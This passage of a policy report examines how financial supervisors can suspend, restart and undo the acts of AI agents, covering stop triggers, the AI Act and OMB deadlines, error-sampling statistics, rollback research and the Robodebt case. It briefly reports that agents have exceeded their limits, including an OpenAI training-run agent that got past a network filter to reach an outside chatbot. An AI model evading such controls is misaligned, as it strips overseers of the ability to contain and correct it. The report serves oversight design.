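Others want to keep human overseers but trust them less. Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", which TechDispatch summarises in six principles, including limited terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person, and published tests of how well the oversight works. Laux concedes that this would not guarantee risk-free systems. Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can provide effective control if the designers intend it to and can give a substantive argument that it does.

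All of these positions put the burden of proof on the authority, and they disagree mainly over who must be convinced. An internal test is faster and can draw on confidential files, but the department that wants the agent has an interest in the agent passing. Approval by a parliament would be more independent, but a parliament could hardly repeat it after every model update. A supervisor could ask parliament to approve the kinds of acts an agent may take and the minimum catch rate for reviewers, and have an outside auditor run the planted tests after each update.

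## When a system must be suspended, and when it may restart

An override corrects the acts that an official has noticed, but a faulty agent will repeat its mistake until the authority suspends it. The department that runs the agent is poorly suited to order a suspension during an incident, because stopping the agent creates a growing backlog and the next update might fix the problem anyway. Congress addressed similar hesitation over weak banks by tying regulatory action to capital ratios, and a supervisor can likewise commit itself to suspending an agent when set triggers are met. AI agents have repeatedly exceeded their limits, so the authority must be able to stop an agent even if it does not follow an instruction to stop.

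### What sets off a stop

No law prescribes the scheme below. It is a proposal for an agent that writes to banks and closes minor findings.

| Trigger | Who detects it | Who may stop the agent | How fast | Extent of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act outside the mandate | The gateway, or an official reading the log | Software, or any official on duty | Seconds after detection | Total if the act went through, otherwise that type of act |
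| Serious incident | Often the bank | Any official on duty | Minutes | Everything that reaches banks |
| Errors or drift above a limit | Officials who review a sample | Software, or the responsible official | As soon as the count reaches the limit | The type of decision affected |
| Loss of logs or of the ability to stop | An automatic check | Software, or IT staff who cut off access | Seconds | Total |
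| Changed model version | The vendor's notice, or a regular test | Software | Before the new version acts | Every act needs approval again |
| Court order | The court | The head of the authority | By the date in the order | Whatever the order covers |

If an agent limited to twenty letters a day tries to send a twenty-first and the gateway blocks it, the control has worked, and the cause may be a simple miscount. The authority can stop the letters and leave the rest of the agent running while an official checks the log. But if the agent has opened an enforcement file that its mandate excludes, a control has failed, and the authority should cut off all the agent's access immediately because nobody knows what else it can reach.

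A serious incident might be a message about a bank's cash shortage sent to the wrong address. The bank may notice before the authority does, so it needs a telephone number answered at night by someone with the power to stop the agent without asking a manager. Ordinary IT monitoring would probably show nothing wrong. According to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework for examiners recognises that an AI system can run normally in technical terms while taking harmful actions. The framework suggests that banks consider circuit breakers, which halt activity at a preset point, and ways to suspend or terminate an agent.

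An agent should stop when its actions are no longer logged, even if nobody has found an error, because the authority could no longer show what the agent did or find the acts it needs to reverse. The authority should also test the stop, for example by halting the agent once a month without warning and measuring how long it takes until the last letter goes out.

A new version number is the easiest sign that a model has changed, but an agent can change without one. The White House's Office of Management and Budget defines a "significant modification" as a change to an AI application or its context that makes earlier evaluations or training misleading. By that definition, moving an agent from small savings banks to large trading banks could count even if its code stays the same. Agents also change as they accumulate memory. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour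 drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. A supervisor could check for drift by running a copy of the agent on the same hundred closed cases every Monday and comparing the answers.

A court may suspend one decision, one type of decision or the whole system. The financial supervisor can limit the suspension to what the court ordered only if its software can separate them. A data protection authority can also ban the processing of personal data, which would stop a tool that vets directors. Such orders tend to come after the harm has built up, so they cannot replace the supervisor's own triggers for suspension.

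### The duty to suspend under the AI Act

Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system, to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the act.

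A serious incident triggers a separate duty to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The act's narrow definition of such incidents covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A series of discriminatory refusals to approve directors might qualify, but a hundred mistaken letters to banks probably would not.

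The article sets no error limit and no conditions for restarting, and the deployer judges whether it has reason to suspect a risk. A supervisor that builds its own system is both provider and deployer, so it sends one of the two notices to itself. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which probably excludes most of a supervisor's tools. It does not apply to the stand-alone uses in Annex III until December 2027.

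Article 79 gives the market surveillance authority the power to intervene. For the ECB, that authority would be the European Data Protection Supervisor. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the act. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority can itself restrict or prohibit the system.

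In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* points out that this power, read literally, covers any AI system, not just high-risk ones. It could therefore apply to a supervisor's agent that Article 26(5) does not cover. But the order depends on a breach of the act, and the act places few requirements on systems outside the high-risk category.

The procedure is also slow for software, since an agent that makes 600 decisions a day could make 9,000 more in 15 working days. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more generally that intermittent oversight does not give regulators suitable tools to intervene in agents' actions. A faster stop has to be designed into the system. The act's preamble calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, but only "where appropriate".

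### The American deadline of April 2026

In memorandum M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave federal agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply by that date.

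AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on both companies and individuals, and it can apply even when a person oversees the decision. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Agencies can be stricter, and the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

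US financial supervisors take part in this scheme. The Federal Reserve's *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum*, updated in October 2026, states that the memorandum directs the Board to file a plan every two years. Under the FDIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Compliance Plan*, executives decide whether to continue a high-impact use with safeguards, continue it under a waiver, or end it.

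However, the supervisors may have few tools that count as high-impact. Most financial regulators told GAO that AI informs staff decisions but is not the only source for them. But an output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one. If examiners open an inspection mainly because a model flagged a bank, the flag might count as a principal basis even though they also read the file.

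The government's 2025 inventory lists about 3,600 AI uses, excluding defence and intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. GovExec (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies presumed another 110 to be high-impact but then decided they were not, often because the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to establish whether AI was part of the decision at all.

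Some agencies stopped systems when the deadline passed. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two office assistants, which may well be correct, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. The clearest example of a waiver that FedScoop found was also at Energy, for a document search tool, even though the department did not class the tool as high-impact. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

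Homeland Security posted its AI inventory months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the immigration enforcement agency took a licence-plate tool that had been in operation since September 2025 and moved it back to the pilot stage, where the safeguards are not mandatory. The agency also removed the entries on the tool's safeguards. The border agency downgraded an identity tool without giving a reason and deleted risk information from its entry.

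Because these are the agencies' own reports, we cannot establish from them how many systems actually stopped or whether any had caused harm. The reports do show that an agency can avoid a suspension trigger by reclassifying the system. A supervisor should therefore keep a system suspended while a proposal to reclassify it is pending, and require written reasons for the change and the consent of someone outside the department that uses the system. US law already requires something similar of a regulator that wants to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open.

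### Nine errors in two hundred decisions

M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using AI when safeguards are missing, but an agent with all its safeguards in place can still start to make more mistakes. An authority has to choose its own limit on errors. For example, officials might thoroughly review a random sample of 200 of an agent's decisions each week. If the agent normally gets 2% wrong, or about four of the 200, they might set a rule that it must stop when a sample contains nine or more errors.

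Even an agent that works as usual will sometimes reach nine by bad luck. If errors occur independently, the chance of exactly k errors is

C(200, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(200 − k)

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions from 200. The chances for zero to eight errors add up to 97.98%. A false alarm therefore has a chance of 2.02% in any week, which makes about one a year. If the true error rate rises to 5%, the same calculation gives a 67.3% chance of nine errors or more. The trigger would catch the change in the first week about two times out of three, and within two weeks about 89% of the time.

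A lower limit catches more but also stops a normal agent more often:

| Stop at | Chance of a false alarm each week | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a 5% error rate each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 errors | 2.0% | 1.0 | 67.3% |
| 8 errors | 4.9% | 2.6 | 78.7% |
| 7 errors | 10.9% | 5.6 | 87.6% |
| 6 errors | 21.3% | 11.1 | 93.8% |

If the agent makes 3,000 decisions a week, a rise in its error rate from 2% to 5% means 90 additional errors a week. Lowering the limit from nine to seven shortens the average wait for an alarm from 1.49 to 1.14 weeks, which avoids about 31 errors each time the rate rises this far. It also adds between four and five false alarms a year. Suppose each false alarm takes two days to clear up, during which officials handle 1,200 decisions by hand. At 20 minutes per decision, the additional false alarms take officials about 1,840 hours a year, close to a full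 working year for one person. That isn't worthwhile if the agent sends reminders, but it could be if the agent closes findings about loan valuations, where a single mistake can hide a loss.

A larger sample improves both figures. With 400 decisions a week and a limit of 15 errors, the chance of a false alarm stays just under 2%, and the chance of catching a 5% rate rises to about 90%. But reviewing the extra 200 decisions takes 67 hours a week, so over a year this adds more work than the lower limit does.

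The trigger is poor at detecting slow drift. If the error rate rises gradually from 2% to 3%, a 50% increase, the sample reaches nine errors in only about 15% of weeks. Over four weeks, the weekly limit has a 48% chance of catching this and an 8% chance of a false alarm. A limit of 25 errors across the 800 decisions sampled in those four weeks would have about a 45% chance of catching it, with only about a 2% chance of a false alarm. An authority could use the weekly limit for sudden faults and the four-week limit for drift, though using both would raise the overall chance of a false alarm.

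All these figures are correct only if the officials who review the sample find every error. If they find only half, a true error rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the weekly trigger goes off in fewer than 7% of weeks instead of 67%. The authority could detect this problem with planted test cases, then lower the limit or give reviewers more time.

Errors also tend to come in groups. One faulty template can produce nine at once, even if the agent's other work has not got worse. The alarm has then detected a real fault, but the authority only needs to withdraw the template.

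### Stopping only the affected steps

Suppose an agent tries to ask a bank why its property loans have shrunk, and the gateway holds the request for an official's approval. The agent cannot compare the reply with the bank's accounts or propose closing the query until the bank has answered. Meanwhile, it can still check the same bank's liquidity report and continue its work on every other bank.

A partial suspension works the same way on a larger scale. If sampled errors show that the agent chooses the wrong templates, the authority stops new requests and whatever depends on them, while the agent keeps reading reports and filing replies to earlier requests. The banks keep their deadlines, and officials have less to take over.

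Suspending only part of the work is safe only if the system records which earlier results each step uses. If the agent has misread one bank's bad loans, for example, the wrong figure may enter the average it uses to judge twenty similar banks. Suspending work on the first bank alone would leave that average in use. The suspension has to cover every step that relied on the faulty result, directly or indirectly. If nobody can identify those steps, the authority should suspend everything.

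Shutting a system down completely is also risky if the system gives warnings. A tool that watches for sudden withdrawals of deposits might send false alarms, but switching it off could cause the supervisor to miss a bank run. It is safer to remove the tool's power to write to banks and keep its alerts on officials' screens, marked as unreliable.

Suspending a tool also does not pause legal deadlines. If the tool sorts notifications that count as approved once a deadline passes, officials have to sort them by hand from the day it is suspended.

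When an agent is suspended, the fallback needs enough staff to take over its cases. If the agent handles 600 cases a day and an official needs 20 minutes for each, the work takes 200 hours a day, or 25 people working eight hours. If the authority has kept only five, they can deal with 120 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 480 a day and reaches 4,800 after two working weeks. The authority therefore needs an order of priority, with legal deadlines and urgent risks to depositors first and reminders last.

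Those five people may be hard to keep. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports this view from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. An authority with too few people to review an agent's work will also have too few to do that work themselves. Under the FDIC's plan, executives consider continuity of operations before they terminate a high-impact use. This is reasonable, but executives without a fallback way to do the work will find it very hard to terminate the use. Doing the work manually for one full day each quarter would show whether the fallback really exists and would give officials practice.

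### Conditions for a restart

Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it, because a mistaken restart repeats a harm the authority already knows about. While the system is down, the authority needs to preserve the evidence of what went wrong, because technicians who begin with repairs may overwrite the version that caused the fault. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Compliance Plan* sets a sensible order for noncompliant systems: suspend access, halt operations, secure the data and then start repairs.

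Before a restart, the authority must know what caused the fault, which normally means that technicians can reproduce the error and make it disappear. Officials must also have found the other acts affected by the fault and decided what to do about them. The log and the stop mechanism must have passed a new test. If there is a court order, its terms take precedence, however good the repair.

Sometimes the alarm was false and there is no cause to find. The authority can check by reviewing a second sample of 200 decisions, but one good result may not settle the question. Suppose the first sample had nine errors and the second has four, the normal number. Nine errors are about ten times as likely at a true error rate of 5% as at 2%, while four are about eleven times as likely at 2% as at 5%. The two results nearly cancel out, so an authority that initially thought both rates equally plausible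 would still find them about equally plausible and would need a third sample.

Tests after a repair should also include unfamiliar cases. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine and lost money. With better models and oversight tools, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal. A supervisor that tests a repaired agent only on the bank where it failed could likewise miss problems that would appear at other banks.

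AI developers' own pauses in 2026 show how difficult it is to say when a stop should end. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies suspended only particular kinds of work.

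The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. The incident came about three weeks after the company had restarted its largest run following an earlier pause. The restart may have been unrelated to the incident, but the earlier pause had not removed every way for an agent to reach outside systems.

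OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to the Associated Press. Outsiders cannot check a company's confidence, and the company that bears the burden of the pause also decides when it ends. A supervisor's operating department with a backlog of 4,800 cases would be in the same position. The authority should therefore write down the tests before the repair begins, and an official from outside that department should confirm that the agent has passed.

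Even then, the agent should return in stages. For the first two weeks, officials could approve every act of the type that failed. For the next four weeks, the agent could act alone while officials review twice the usual sample. If the same trigger goes off again during those six weeks, the agent should lose its permission for that type of act, and the department would have to apply for a new mandate as if the agent had never done the work before.

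## How a system's acts are undone

Suspending a faulty agent prevents new mistakes, but its earlier acts remain in force. To undo them, an authority may need three separate operations: technicians reinstall an earlier version of the software, officials correct the data and records that the faulty version produced, and the authority revokes or amends the legal acts based on them.

Reinstalling a scoring system leaves its earlier wrong scores in the database until someone recalculates them. A capital decision based on those scores normally binds the bank, even if it is unlawful, until the authority or a court removes it. If the authority revokes the decision but leaves the wrong scores in the file, next year's review may use them again.

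### Checkpoints, replay, delay and compensation

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that can save an agent's files and running programs between steps and later return to any saved point. In system and database administration tests, it added only 1–3% to task time. But a checkpoint covers only the agent's own environment. Guo and colleagues point out that rewinding an agent's conversation does not undo a database update, so their system also records how to reverse each change it makes to an outside service.

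Restoring a checkpoint can also erase what people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to remove an agent's edit from a file that someone else had later changed. Restoring the whole file destroyed the later work in all eight tests. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit in the four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where the edits were on the same line, it left the file for a person to sort out. The test files were small and artificial, but a supervisor that restored a week-old copy of its database would likewise lose the notes its officials had added since.

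A log of everything that entered the system can prevent this loss. Brown and Patterson (2003) built an email store on this principle in *Undo for Operators*, and USENIX's *Support Operator Trial and Error?* summarises the method as rewind, repair and redo. A supervisor would restore the scores to their state on the day before the fault, install the corrected model and re-enter the banks' reports in their original order. The replay must not resend letters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an agent from a checkpoint can repeat its external actions unless the system records which ones it has already released.

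Delaying an act is simpler than undoing it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds an agent's messages in an outbox until the whole task has passed a check. If the task fails, the system discards the messages before anyone outside sees them. Cordon stopped the harmful effects in all 45 risky test workflows, while adaptations of existing safeguards stopped them in 14. However, delay only helps if someone finds the fault before the messages are released. If an agent writes four letters a day and officials discover a fault after ten days, a one-day hold lets them stop only four of the forty letters.

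Once an act has left the authority, the authority can only offset it with a new act, called a compensating action. The method comes from databases. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed "sagas", which split a long transaction into short steps and pair each step with an operation that cancels it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents. Its system logs every completed step and, if a later one fails permanently, works backwards through the log to cancel dependent steps before the steps they depend on.

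Suppose an agent opens a query about a bank, sends the bank a letter and books an inspector to discuss the reply. To undo this, the system cancels the inspector's booking, withdraws the letter and then closes the query. If it closed the query first and then broke down, the bank would still be preparing a reply that no official was expecting.

The system that Perera and colleagues built treats a step as having no side effects if it cannot find an action to compensate for it. That would be dangerous for a supervisor, since a message disclosing a bank's cash shortage has serious effects that nothing can offset. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat any unrecognised action as irreversible. They consider exact restoration possible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, it can be restored without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A letter cannot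 meet the last condition once a bank has read it.

An authority can combine these methods. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out reversible acts at once, compensates for them if the task fails, and holds irreversible acts until the task is settled. In a test with emails, the system blocked all 500 invalid messages and released all 500 valid ones. The approach depends on someone having correctly classified each act as reversible or irreversible beforehand.

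### How often agents recover from their own mistakes

Agents are much worse at recovering from a fault than at doing the original task. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a service carries out an agent's request but the confirmation is lost, so the agent does not know whether the request succeeded. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that just tried again repeated the act in 53.3% of trials. A supervisor's agent could send a bank the same request twice in this way.

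The main study used two small open models, but the gap was similar in an extension with commercial models. A unique number on each request solved the problem in the three workflows where the receiving service checked for repeats, but most services did not check.

The authority's mail gateway, not the model, should assign the number to each operation. In a pilot with 17 cases, *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found that the model tended to give the same operation a new number when it tried again, so the number did not show that the operation was a repeat.

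The main study looked at failures that arose naturally when an agent's code stopped halfway. The agent's attempt to continue caused harm in 30 of 143 such cases, an estimated 24.6% after weighting the sample. Two thirds of the harmful attempts repeated an action already completed, while others emptied a shopping cart or ordered the wrong product. In all 30 cases, the harm remained at the end of the run. A monitor that looked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates in the wider sample but only 41% of all harmful attempts. Most cases came from one shopping application and many from older models, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a supervisor's agent would cause harm, though the kinds of mistake are more likely to be similar.

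Stronger models do not clearly solve the problem. Perera and colleagues asked agents to book flights for three people. The third booking was set to fail, so the agents had to cancel the first two. Their system succeeded in two of three runs with a fast, cheap model and in none of three with a more advanced one. *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system based on sagas, succeeded in one run with the first model and in none with the second. Three runs are too few to rank the models or the systems.

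Better infrastructure helps, but not enough to leave recovery to the agent. When Mohammadi and colleagues injected faults into tool calls at a rate of 30%, their system finished 57% of tasks cleanly. The figure was 53% for replaying from a checkpoint, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and at most 7% for the other methods. After a fault, an authority should therefore use its own logs to establish what the agent sent or changed, and have officials decide on the repair.

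### Revoking a decision

To remove a legal act, the authority normally has to adopt another one, which can apply from the date of the original act or only for the future. Suppose a supervisor set a bank's capital add-on too high in March, the bank fell short of it in April, and the supervisor revokes it in June. The breach stands if the revocation applies only from June, but if it applies from March, there was no breach and a fine for it loses its basis.

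Germany's Administrative Procedure Act sets different rules for undoing a decision depending on whether it was lawful and whether it benefited the recipient. Section 48 covers unlawful decisions and section 49 covers lawful ones.

| | Decision burdens the bank | Decision benefits the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | The authority may withdraw it for the past or the future | The authority may withdraw it for the past or the future, but must protect justified reliance |
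| Lawful | The authority may revoke it for the future, unless it would have to issue the same decision again | The authority may revoke it only on listed grounds, and normally only for the future |

The law protects recipients who relied on a decision in two ways. If the decision granted money, the authority may have to leave the decision in place, especially when the recipient has already spent the money. If it granted something else, such as a permission, the authority may withdraw it but must compensate the recipient for losses from justifiably relying on it. A bank that supplied false figures, or should obviously have noticed the error, gets neither protection.

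The authority normally has one year to withdraw a favourable decision, counted from when it learns of the facts that justify doing so. It could therefore still withdraw a decision even if a fault in the model went unnoticed for three years. The German Banking Act removes the one-year limit for bank licences.

EU law has no general statute of this kind, but the EU courts have developed similar principles. An EU institution may withdraw an unlawful favourable decision retroactively only if it acts within a reasonable time and respects the recipient's legitimate expectations. In *de Compte* (1997), the European Parliament had recognised an official's illness as occupational and withdrew the recognition about three months later. The Court of Justice annulled the withdrawal, even though Parliament had acted quickly, because the official had been entitled to trust the original decision.

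A faulty model does not automatically make a decision unlawful. If inspectors' findings independently justify the same capital requirement, the decision may stand. If the official gave weight to a false score, she exercised her discretion on the wrong facts, and the case for withdrawing the decision retroactively is much stronger. The authority can tell these cases apart only if the official recorded her reasons.

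A bank can also seek reversal of a decision under Article 24 of the regulation that established European banking supervision. It has one month to request a review by the ECB's Administrative Board of Review, a panel of independent experts. The panel checks procedure and substance but respects the ECB's discretion. It must give its opinion within two months, but the opinion does not bind the ECB. The Governing Council then repeals the decision or replaces it with an identical or amended one. The decision stays in force during the review unless the Governing Council suspends it.

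*10 years of Banking Union case law* (Petit and Beck, 2024) describes an early example in which L-Bank, a German regional development bank, objected in 2014 to coming under direct ECB supervision. The ECB adopted a second decision after an internal review, and the bank challenged that decision in court and lost.

A bank normally has two months to challenge a decision in the EU courts, which can annul it but do not set a new capital requirement. An annulled decision is treated as if it had never been made, though a court may preserve some of its effects. In 2021, for example, the Court of Justice annulled a decision on a German bank's contribution to the EU fund for failing banks, but kept it in effect for up to six months so that the authority could replace it.

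### Three hundred banks, ten days

In an invented example, a supervisor that follows the ECB's procedural rules uses a model to score 300 banks every day. After an update, the model treats state-guaranteed loans as unguaranteed, so banks with many of them look riskier than they are. Officials discover the error after ten days. By then the model has produced 3,000 scores, and the supervisor has sent 40 information requests, signed 5 capital decisions and published 1 announcement.

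Technicians reinstall the earlier version within an hour. They then rerun the ten days of reports through it and find that 70 banks had a wrong score. They keep the wrong scores, clearly marked, as proof of what officials saw when they signed.

Next, the supervisor has to find everything that relied on the scores. A search for the 70 banks finds the capital decisions for banks A, B and C but misses those for banks D and E, which have no guaranteed loans and had correct scores throughout. Those two decisions used the average of similar banks, and the faulty scores had pushed that average up, so D and E looked safer than they were.

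Chen and colleagues address this problem by recording which results each later step draws on, even when the original figure no longer appears in the text. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) uses a similar record, kept as a graph, to notify later steps of a failure. But software can't record that an official saw a red flag on her screen and mentioned it in a meeting, so the supervisor also has to ask the people who signed.

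With the corrected scores, the supervisor would still have sent 12 of the 40 information requests. It withdraws the 18 unanswered requests among the other 28. Ten banks have already replied and cannot recover the time they spent. If one of these replies reveals a real problem, the supervisor can hardly ignore it, although the bank may dispute the use of information obtained by mistake.

The five capital decisions need different treatment:

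| Bank | Effect of the fault | Repair | What the repair cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Officials cited the score, but inspectors' findings support the same add-on | New decision with the same add-on and corrected reasons | The bank's legal costs |
| B | Add-on of 2% instead of 1.5% | Reduce it from the start | Loans the bank refused to make |
| C | The score was the main reason for the add-on | Revoke it from the start | Loans the bank sold at a loss to meet the add-on |
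| D | Requirement too low | Raise it for the future | Capital the bank has paid out as dividends |
| E | Requirement too low | Raise it for the future | A takeover approved on the strength of the lower requirement |

Bank A also cannot have had the usual two weeks to comment on the score, which was at most ten days old when the official signed the decision. Even though the add-on was right, the supervisor should hear the bank again before confirming the figure.

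Raising the requirement retroactively would put banks D and E in breach for a period when they did what the supervisor had told them to do. Setting a higher requirement for the future, with time to raise the capital, protects depositors without this unfairness.

The takeover approval relied on an earlier decision. While officials were still tracing the fault, another department saw that bank E had capital to spare and approved its purchase of a smaller bank. The sale closed the same day. If the supervisor had flagged all five files as soon as it suspended the model, that department would have known to wait. Flagging takes minutes and changes nobody's rights, so it should come before any analysis of who was affected and how.

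The hardest act to undo is the announcement that bank C needed more capital because of weaknesses in its lending. The supervisor can publish a correction through the same channels and state plainly that its software was at fault. But readers have already acted on the news, and some may take the correction as a further sign of trouble. If depositors have withdrawn €400 million, revoking the add-on does not bring the money back. The central bank may be able to replace the cash with a loan, but this would not restore customers' trust.

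### Should rollback be mandatory?

There is a good argument for requiring an authority to reverse everything that a faulty system caused. An authority that reviews its own mistakes has an interest in finding them harmless, and a bank may not know that a model affected the authority's decision about it. A strict rule would remove the temptation to leave doubtful decisions in place.

But such a rule would produce bad results even in the example. It would lift bank A's add-on although inspectors had found good reasons for it, and depositors would bear the risk. It would also require the supervisor to revoke the approval of bank E's takeover after the sellers had received their money and the two banks had begun to combine their accounts. Neither the sellers nor the customers had any part in the error.

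In other cases, reversal comes too late to help. Petit and Beck describe how the ECB withdrew the licence of Trasta Komercbanka, a Latvian bank, which led to its liquidation. The liquidator revoked the authority of the lawyer contesting the withdrawal, and the EU's General Court rejected the bank's action for that reason. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that this infringed the bank's right to effective judicial protection, so its action could proceed. The shareholders' own action was blocked because the withdrawal did not directly concern them.

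Pilatus Bank's action failed because its directors had authorised the lawyer after the Maltese authority had appointed someone else to represent the bank. Neither case involved AI or established that the ECB was wrong to withdraw the licence. But they show that a bank that has lost its licence may have to litigate over who can represent it before a court considers reversing the withdrawal.

Suppose a faulty score contributed to the withdrawal of a bank's licence, and depositors then rushed to take out their money. A court could annul the decision two years later and the bank would regain its licence, but by then its customers would have accounts elsewhere and its staff would have other jobs. The only remaining remedy might be compensation, which under EU law generally requires a sufficiently serious breach by the institution. That is hard to prove when the law gives the institution wide discretion.

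A duty to reopen every decision affected by a system fault would work better than a duty to reverse it. The authority would flag the decision at once, tell the bank about the fault and decide by a fixed date whether to revoke, amend or confirm the decision. If the decision burdens the bank, the authority should reverse it by default, and upholding it should require written reasons and the consent of an official who did not sign the original. If the decision benefits the bank, the authority should weigh the bank's reliance on it and the effect on third parties before choosing a remedy.

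The safeguard for a licence withdrawal or a public warning has to come before the official signs it. A second team should recalculate every model output in the file from the bank's original reports, using a different method or a separate version of the software. This takes a few days, which the authority may not have during a bank run. In that case, the official should decide on evidence that people can check directly, such as the bank's cash position, and leave the model's score out of the file.

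## Public authorities that stopped and reversed automated decisions

An authority has to accept that an automated system is at fault before it can reopen the decisions the system affected. Australia's welfare administration took five years to accept this, while England's exam regulator took weeks. Both eventually withdrew their systems' results on a large scale, as did Michigan's unemployment agency. Australia and Michigan used programmed rules, and England used a statistical formula. None of the systems was an AI agent or belonged to a financial supervisor.

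### Robodebt

Australian welfare recipients report their income every fortnight because their benefit for that fortnight depends on it. From July 2015, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual income data from the tax office, which its software spread evenly over the year. If a casual worker earned A$26,000 from one employer in the first six months of the year and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the rest, the software would count A$1,000 as income in each of the 26 fortnights and flag A$13,000 as undeclared. It sent recipients a letter asking them to explain the difference, then a debt notice if they couldn't, often because they no longer had payslips from years before.

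The royal commission that later investigated the Robodebt scheme found no meaningful human intervention in calculating the debts or notifying people of them, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

Lawyers first warned the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, in November 2014, before the scheme began. They advised that averaging did not comply with the legislation, as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. In March, a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that did not mention averaging or any legal risk. The proposal was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a Human Services manager had intentionally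 misled Social Services officials during the drafting.

In January 2017, after heavy public criticism, Human Services paused the system to fix problems that recipients had experienced. The department resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April that it complied with the law. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer the official for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

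By 30 May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, according to Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The government neither changed the method nor asked a court to rule on it. In June, a Senate committee recommended putting the scheme on hold, according to Victoria Legal Aid.

The government stopped only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of income averaging were unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that on 19 November the government announced it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

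Refunds began in July 2020 and reached A$723.1 million by the end of March 2021, according to ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*. Two class-action settlements added A$112 million and up to A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost above A$2.4 billion, but that figure seems to include the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, which the government had no legal basis to claim.

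The later settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had contributed to the death. Beach (2026) approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* but wrote that no sum could be adequate. Claimants who choose an individual assessment may wait until July 2028, more than eight years after Robodebt stopped.

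### MiDAS

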